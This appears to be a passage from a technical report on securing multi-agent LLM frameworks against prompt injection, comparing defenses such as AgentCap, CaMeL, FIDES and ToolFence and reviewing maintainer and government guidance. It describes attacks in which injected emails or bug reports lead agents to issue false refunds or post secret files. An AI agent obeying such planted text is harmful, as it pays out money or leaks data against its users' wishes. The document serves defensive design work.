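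A model could write the policy instead, as in Progent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared Progent with AgentCap, their system with handwritten policies, on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. Both stopped about the same share of attacks, but Progent completed 59.6 percent of tasks under attack, against 74.9 percent for AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

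ToolFence also uses a model to write its rules, but that model receives only the user's request and the tool definitions. If the agent later needs a permission that the rules don't include, a second model decides whether to add it. On one benchmark, agents under attack completed 44.3 percent of tasks with this review and 35.8 percent without it, which was fewer than agents with no protection completed.

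Attackers can also deceive the reviewing model. By spreading instructions over several records, they can make a harmful step look necessary for the task, and the model may permit too much. In tests, 20.1 to 38.3 percent of such attacks succeeded against ToolFence, depending on the agent's model. Mellafe Zuvic's rule against model-written policy avoids this risk but requires people to anticipate every legitimate request.

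### Tasks that resist a narrow grant

People can anticipate fairly well what a refund will require, because the order record contains the amount and the card. "Sort out this customer's complaint" is harder to anticipate, because the agent may need to issue a refund, send a replacement or only apologize, and the clerk won't know which until someone has read the thread. Granting permission for all three leaves room for misuse, but granting permission for only one may stop the agent from helping.

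Most of the failed tasks in the CaMeL experiments had a related cause. The need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, and the finished program could not accommodate that step. An ordinary agent would have called another tool.

In some tasks, an agent should follow instructions from an outside source. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a code with instructions to enter it on a confirmation page, so an agent that ignored all outside instructions could not log in.

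A practical compromise for the shop is to give the agents broad permission to read and draft, but require a separate grant from finance for any payment the order record doesn't justify. Finance would have to make more decisions, but only about exceptions.

### Harm without a tool call

None of these controls can stop an agent that misleads a person without calling a tool. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say that AgentCap does not cover attacks that target only the agent's written answer. Costa and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that change text without changing the agent's actions. For instance, an email could tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and FIDES might send that summary to the user.

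Text can also cause a payment indirectly. Suppose the broker has refused the 4,000 euros, and the mail reader then reports to the clerk that finance has approved the larger sum. If the clerk is allowed to raise the limit and does so because of the report, the next token will permit the payment, and the broker, still working correctly, will allow it.

### Use with AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI

AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI include none of these designs. FIDES, which is part of AutoGen's successor, is the closest to a finished integration.

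| Design | Where it has run | Connection to the three frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation broker | Its developers' own test program | None; they leave integration to future work |
| ScopeGate | LangChain and LlamaIndex, with a mock payment system | Public demonstration code for LangChain, on which LangGraph builds |
| AgentCap | Two benchmarks, through adapters | None, but it can protect tools that agents reach through MCP |
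| CaMeL and multi-CaMeL | Research software with its own interpreter | None |
| FIDES | Microsoft Agent Framework, as an experimental feature | None in AutoGen itself |
| ToolFence | Research software | None |

Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes of the same approach, based on GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, Microsoft Agent Framework and MCP.

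ScopeGate would be the easiest to add, because it makes its decision in a single function. A developer could call that function from LangGraph's tool wrapper, from a CrewAI hook that turns every refusal and error into `HookAborted`, or from inside the refund tool in AutoGen.

CaMeL would take much more work, because its planner and interpreter replace the loop in which an agent reads a result and chooses its next action. For the broker, the shop would have to run each agent as a separate program with its own identity.

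In each case, the shop should also move the payment service's password out of the agents' program and into the program that makes the check. Otherwise, a second copy of the refund tool, or any other code in the same process, could pay the 4,000 euros without passing the check.

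## Whose job is it to supply the checks?

The check on the shop's refunds could come from the framework's maintainers, the shop's developer or the company that runs the payment service. The makers of LangGraph, CrewAI and Microsoft Agent Framework leave most of this work to developers. Their reasons justify leaving out signed messages much better than leaving out checks on tool calls.

### Where the maintainers draw the line

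LangChain's rules for outsiders reporting vulnerabilities set out what it regards as a fault in its own software. LangChain writes that frameworks are "not designed to protect against a model being manipulated through its inputs". It accepts a report of prompt injection only if the injection exploits a defect in the framework's code. The rules cover a project's default behaviour, but the false refund probably wouldn't qualify, because LangGraph would have run the refund tool as designed.

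CrewAI similarly rejects general findings that someone can "jailbreak" a model, or talk it out of its restrictions, unless there is a defect specific to CrewAI. These rules are for sorting bug reports, and a missing feature is not a bug, so they don't settle whether a framework should have it.

LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that a model may use a credential in any way the credential's permissions allow. If a database password permits deletion, they should expect the model to delete data. By the same reasoning, the shop should expect its payments agent to send any sum to any account it can pay using the payment service's password.

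Contributors to LangChain have disagreed about where their responsibility ends. Kennedy (2026), in *docs*, proposed a threat model for Deep Agents, a LangChain package whose agents can work with files and system commands. The draft puts prompt injection out of scope and says the project's responsibility ends at providing a step for human approval. A reviewer asked why, since injection affects many other components. Kennedy replied, "We don't restrict the models our developers can use", so the project can't guarantee how a model behaves. That is a good reason not to promise that a model will behave well, but a check outside the model doesn't depend on that promise. A reviewer also questioned whether the library had one of the protections that the draft listed against harmful commands, which suggests that developers can't be expected to know which protections apply.

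Microsoft calls security a "shared responsibility", in which Agent Framework supplies building blocks and developers validate inputs, secure data and configure tools. Microsoft tells developers to treat the arguments a model writes like text a stranger typed into a website. This guards against a deceived model, but by default the framework runs every tool without asking for approval, which is safe only if the model hasn't been deceived.

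### Signatures inside one process

Maintainers have a strong case against signing messages between agents that share a process. Suppose the framework gave each of the shop's three agents a signing key and verified every message. Two kinds of attacker might try to get a false instruction to the payments agent.

Signing messages wouldn't help against the stranger who wrote the email, because the stranger controls only text. If that text deceived the coordinator into giving a false instruction, code would sign the instruction like any other. And if code fills in the sender's name, a deceived model can't change it, whether or not messages are signed.

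The other attacker has code running inside the process, perhaps from a poisoned package. Python doesn't isolate one agent's memory from another's, so this code could read all three keys. The shop could move the keys to a separate signing service, but the hostile code could request signatures from it using the process's own credentials. The code could also bypass the agents and use the payment password directly.

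Signing therefore stops neither attacker. It becomes useful when text leaves the process and comes back, as LangGraph's checkpoints do. Microsoft warns that restoring a saved session from an untrusted source amounts to accepting untrusted input, because anyone who controls the storage could change a message's role to give it more trust. Another threat model, which Kennedy proposed for LangChain's core packages, makes users responsible for checking that saved LangChain objects come from a trusted source. For checkpoints, the framework is better placed than the developer to do this, because it both writes and reads the bytes. It could add and verify an integrity tag if the developer supplied a key.

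### Policy and friction

No library could include the shop's refund rule, because refund rules differ between businesses. A hotel may return a deposit before the guest arrives, while a shop may give a refund only after the goods come back. Microsoft makes the same argument about message lengths and request rates, saying that Agent Framework sets no limits on them because it "doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario".

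Strict defaults also have drawbacks. If every tool call needed approval, a beginner would have to approve even a weather lookup in their first program. Microsoft suggests in its FIDES announcement that developers stay with ordinary tool calls while prototyping if labelling data would slow them down. Some developers will turn off a check that gets in their way and forget about it, or choose another library.

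Experience with web software suggests that this burden is bearable. Django, a popular Python framework for websites, has long rejected forms by default unless they contain a secret token from the site. This prevents a confused-deputy attack in which another website makes a visitor's browser submit a form on the visitor's behalf. Developers can exempt a page, but they have to do so explicitly in the code. Django became popular with this protection on, although a form token requires much less thought than a refund policy.

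### A required check with the developer's own rule

One argument for building checks into frameworks is that people often skip optional ones. MCP made authentication optional, and many operators left it off, including the company whose customer database Zhou and colleagues found exposed.

A framework also has information that the payment service lacks. The payment service receives an amount, an account and the correct password, none of which shows that the amount came from a stranger's email. The framework handles the email when the mail tool returns it, then the mail reader's report, and finally the payments agent's tool call, so its code could label the email at the first step and keep the label through the last. But ordinary code can bypass the framework, so the service also needs its own check.

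A framework could require a check without writing the policy. When a developer registered a tool that changes something, the framework would require a function that receives the arguments and returns a decision, and the program wouldn't start without one. The shop's function would look up the order, while someone building a prototype could write "allow all". The framework would treat an error in the function as a refusal, which CrewAI's hooks currently don't do. Speed is no obstacle, since Dantuluri and Sundi's broker decided far faster than a model replies.

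Many developers would write "allow all" and never revisit it. A reviewer could at least search the code for those words, whereas a missing hook leaves nothing to search for. The framework would also need a way to identify which tools change something. It could apply the requirement to every tool that its developer hasn't marked as read-only, but a tool marked read-only by mistake would then lose the protection.

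### The boundary around the model

For defending against prompt injection, the boundary between the model's output and the code that acts on it matters more than the boundary around the process. The in-process argument is based on using the process as the trust boundary.

Microsoft's announcement of FIDES illustrates this with an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. Anyone can submit a report, and the agent has tools to read files, write files and post public comments. An attacker's report claims that a maintainer has authorized the agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents.

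1. The tool that fetches the report labels it untrusted.
2. The model reads the report and is fooled.
3. It opens the file of secrets. FIDES allows this, but the contents arrive labelled private.
4. The model tries to post them. The comment tool accepts only public content, so code blocks the call or asks a person.

If the report had contained an instruction to overwrite a file, FIDES would have blocked the overwrite too, because the developer had set the file-writing tool to reject untrusted content.

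All of this can run in one process without a signature. The protection works because a deceived model can only produce text, and text can't edit the labels or skip the check. That would no longer hold if the agent had a tool to run model-written code in that process, since the model could then do whatever hostile code can do.

The same boundary separates agents from one another. Microsoft's safety advice rates a model's replies and tool results as untrusted, and only the developer's system messages as highly trusted. By that standard, the coordinator's instruction is untrusted when it reaches the payments agent, even though the shop owns both agents. *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, part of AWS's security guidance, also warns companies against trusting every internal agent by default. It recommends that agents accept instructions only from authorized coordinators,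 but this wouldn't stop the payment in the refund case because the coordinator is authorized.

### Which primitives belong where

Signatures become more useful when agents run as separate programs. Suppose the coordinator leaves a refund instruction in a queue overnight. TLS protected it on the way there, but anyone who can write to the queue can now change 40 euros to 4,000. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends signatures for messages that wait in queues, pass through intermediaries or cross between trust zones, which are groups of agents with a similar level of risk. For direct messages within a zone, AWS says an encrypted and authenticated connection is typically enough.

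AWS also recommends signing instructions when the receiver needs proof of which agent sent them, but the steps it gives create keys for each trust zone. A key shared by a whole zone wouldn't show which agent had signed, so the shop would need a key for each agent.

When agents from different organizations interact, the receiver can't inspect how the sender's agents work. In *When AI agents interact*, the Australian government's National AI Centre therefore advises organizations whose agents connect to anonymous people or those people's agents to expect attacks and limit what their own agents can access.

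| Primitive | Within one process | Between processes of one organization | Between organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender identity | A name that code fills in and no model can change | A workload identity for each process | An identity from an issuer that both sides accept |
| Secure connection | Not needed | Mutual TLS | Mutual TLS |
| Signed messages | Little benefit, except for state saved elsewhere | Useful for queues and relays | Useful for most instructions, with an expiry time and a defence against reuse |
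| Provenance labels | Useful if code sets them | Useful in a field that no model can write | Only a claim by the other side |
| Check on each tool call | Just before the tool runs | In the program that holds the password | At the receiver, against its own records |
| Narrowed authority | A tool that can refund only one order | A short-lived token tied to one process | A token that also fixes the order, amount and account |
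| Log | Helps with debugging, but hostile code can change it | In a separate program that agents can't alter | One on each side, with signed messages as evidence |

Framework maintainers are best placed to supply most of the checks in the first column, because their code already carries the messages and runs the tools. The developer adds the rule about refunds. Once agents run in separate processes, the shop's administrators or a cloud provider can issue identities, and the program that holds the password can make the final decision. The framework then mainly has to carry credentials and labels between agents without losing them. If a framework supports separate processes but offers no way to supply credentials, as was apparently the case with AutoGen's experimental runtime, developers can't supply their share of the checks.

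### Telescript and JADE

Older agent platforms had several of these primitives. In the 1990s the company General Magic developed Telescript, a language for programs that travelled between computers to do business for their owners. Every Telescript agent had an authority, meaning the person or organization it represented. Other agents could read this authority, and the agent could not hide or falsify it. When an agent moved to a part of the network that someone else controlled, the sending side had to prove the agent's authority cryptographically.

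Each agent also carried a permit that limited its lifetime, size and spending, and which instructions it could use. The agent could read these limits but not loosen them, and a host could impose tighter ones on visiting agents. A spending limit of 40 euros would have stopped the false refund regardless of what the agent believed.

AT&T launched a messaging service based on Telescript in 1994 and closed it in 1996, and General Magic later abandoned the language. By then, companies could offer services more simply over the open web, without running strangers' programs on their machines. Telescript's failure is therefore weak evidence of whether developers would accept permits today.

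Telecom Italia built JADE, a Java framework for agents, around the standards of FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. FIPA standardized how agents find each other and exchange messages, but its lasting standards did little for security. An add-on called JADE-S filled some of the gap by making users log in, assigning each agent to a user, and checking a policy file before an agent could, for example, start another agent or send a message. It also let agents sign and encrypt their messages.

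JADE-S remained an add-on that developers had to install and configure. FIPA became a committee of the engineering association IEEE in 2005, and its standards lost influence as web services spread.

Both platforms show that a framework can enforce identity and permissions while leaving the policy to its users. In Telescript, both were part of the language, so every agent had them, whereas JADE developers could leave them out, as developers can with today's hooks. Neither platform had to deal with agents that mistake data for commands. JADE-S would have accepted the coordinator's signed instruction if its policy let the coordinator message the payments agent.

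### What official guidance asks for, and of whom

OWASP, a software security non-profit, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The seventh entry is insecure inter-agent communication, which Microsoft summarizes as spoofing, intercepting or manipulating messages because of weak authentication or integrity checks. A draft of the entry, *Update ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication*, included six examples covering the layers of a computer network, which suit agents on separate machines. The false refund involved no forged or altered message, so it better fits the eighth entry, which covers one fault spreading across agents.

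Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 multi-agent threats, and OWASP's agentic work came first with 65.3 percent. That figure probably overstates how well it did. Nguyen and colleagues used a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. If the percentage is the average score divided by three, OWASP averaged 1.96, just below that.

The most detailed government advice comes from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, among them the US National Security Agency (NSA). They published it in May 2026 as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with each set of recommendations addressed to particular readers:

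- Developers should give every agent its own cryptographic identity, use mutual TLS for every call between agents, and refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry.
- Developers and vendors should prevent agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.
- Vendors and operators should make systems stop and ask a person when uncertain, and check policy centrally for each action.

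The agencies don't distinguish between people who maintain a framework and people who build applications with it. The distinction matters for the first item. If the shop's agents share a process, mutual TLS between them would connect functions whose keys are in the same memory. For the advice to be useful, the shop would have to run each agent in its own process, and its framework would have to support that.

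Some of the advice is also weaker than it sounds. The agencies recommend mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender can't later deny having sent a message. TLS doesn't provide this. Both ends share the keys that protect the traffic, so the receiver could have made up the record. Only a signature on the message could serve as proof. The agencies also suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, which adds little if all of them have read the same false email. Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude sending customers' money.

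AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration*, which addresses companies that deploy agents, describes five levels of maturity. The third level introduces message signing for traffic that crosses trust boundaries or waits in queues, and the fourth introduces policies that enforce trust boundaries when an agent calls a tool. The shop should adopt those policies before message signing, since a valid signature wouldn't have stopped the false refund. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also puts the duty on deployers, and requires government agencies to establish secure data exchange between agents.

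NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published the same month, gives separate advice on MCP. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the NSA attributes much of the risk to implementations, including weak access controls, poor approval steps and limited audit logs. According to the MCP specification, the protocol can't enforce its own principles on consent, privacy and tool safety. That leaves enforcement to the programs on either side of the connection. When a framework supplies the client, its maintainers share that responsibility.

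The US standards agency NIST has yet to publish controls for multi-agent systems. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to AI. The project was renamed in October 2026, when NIST adopted the administration's term for AI. Its five proposed use cases include multi-agent systems and controls for developers. The only outline on the project page, released in January, covers predictive AI.
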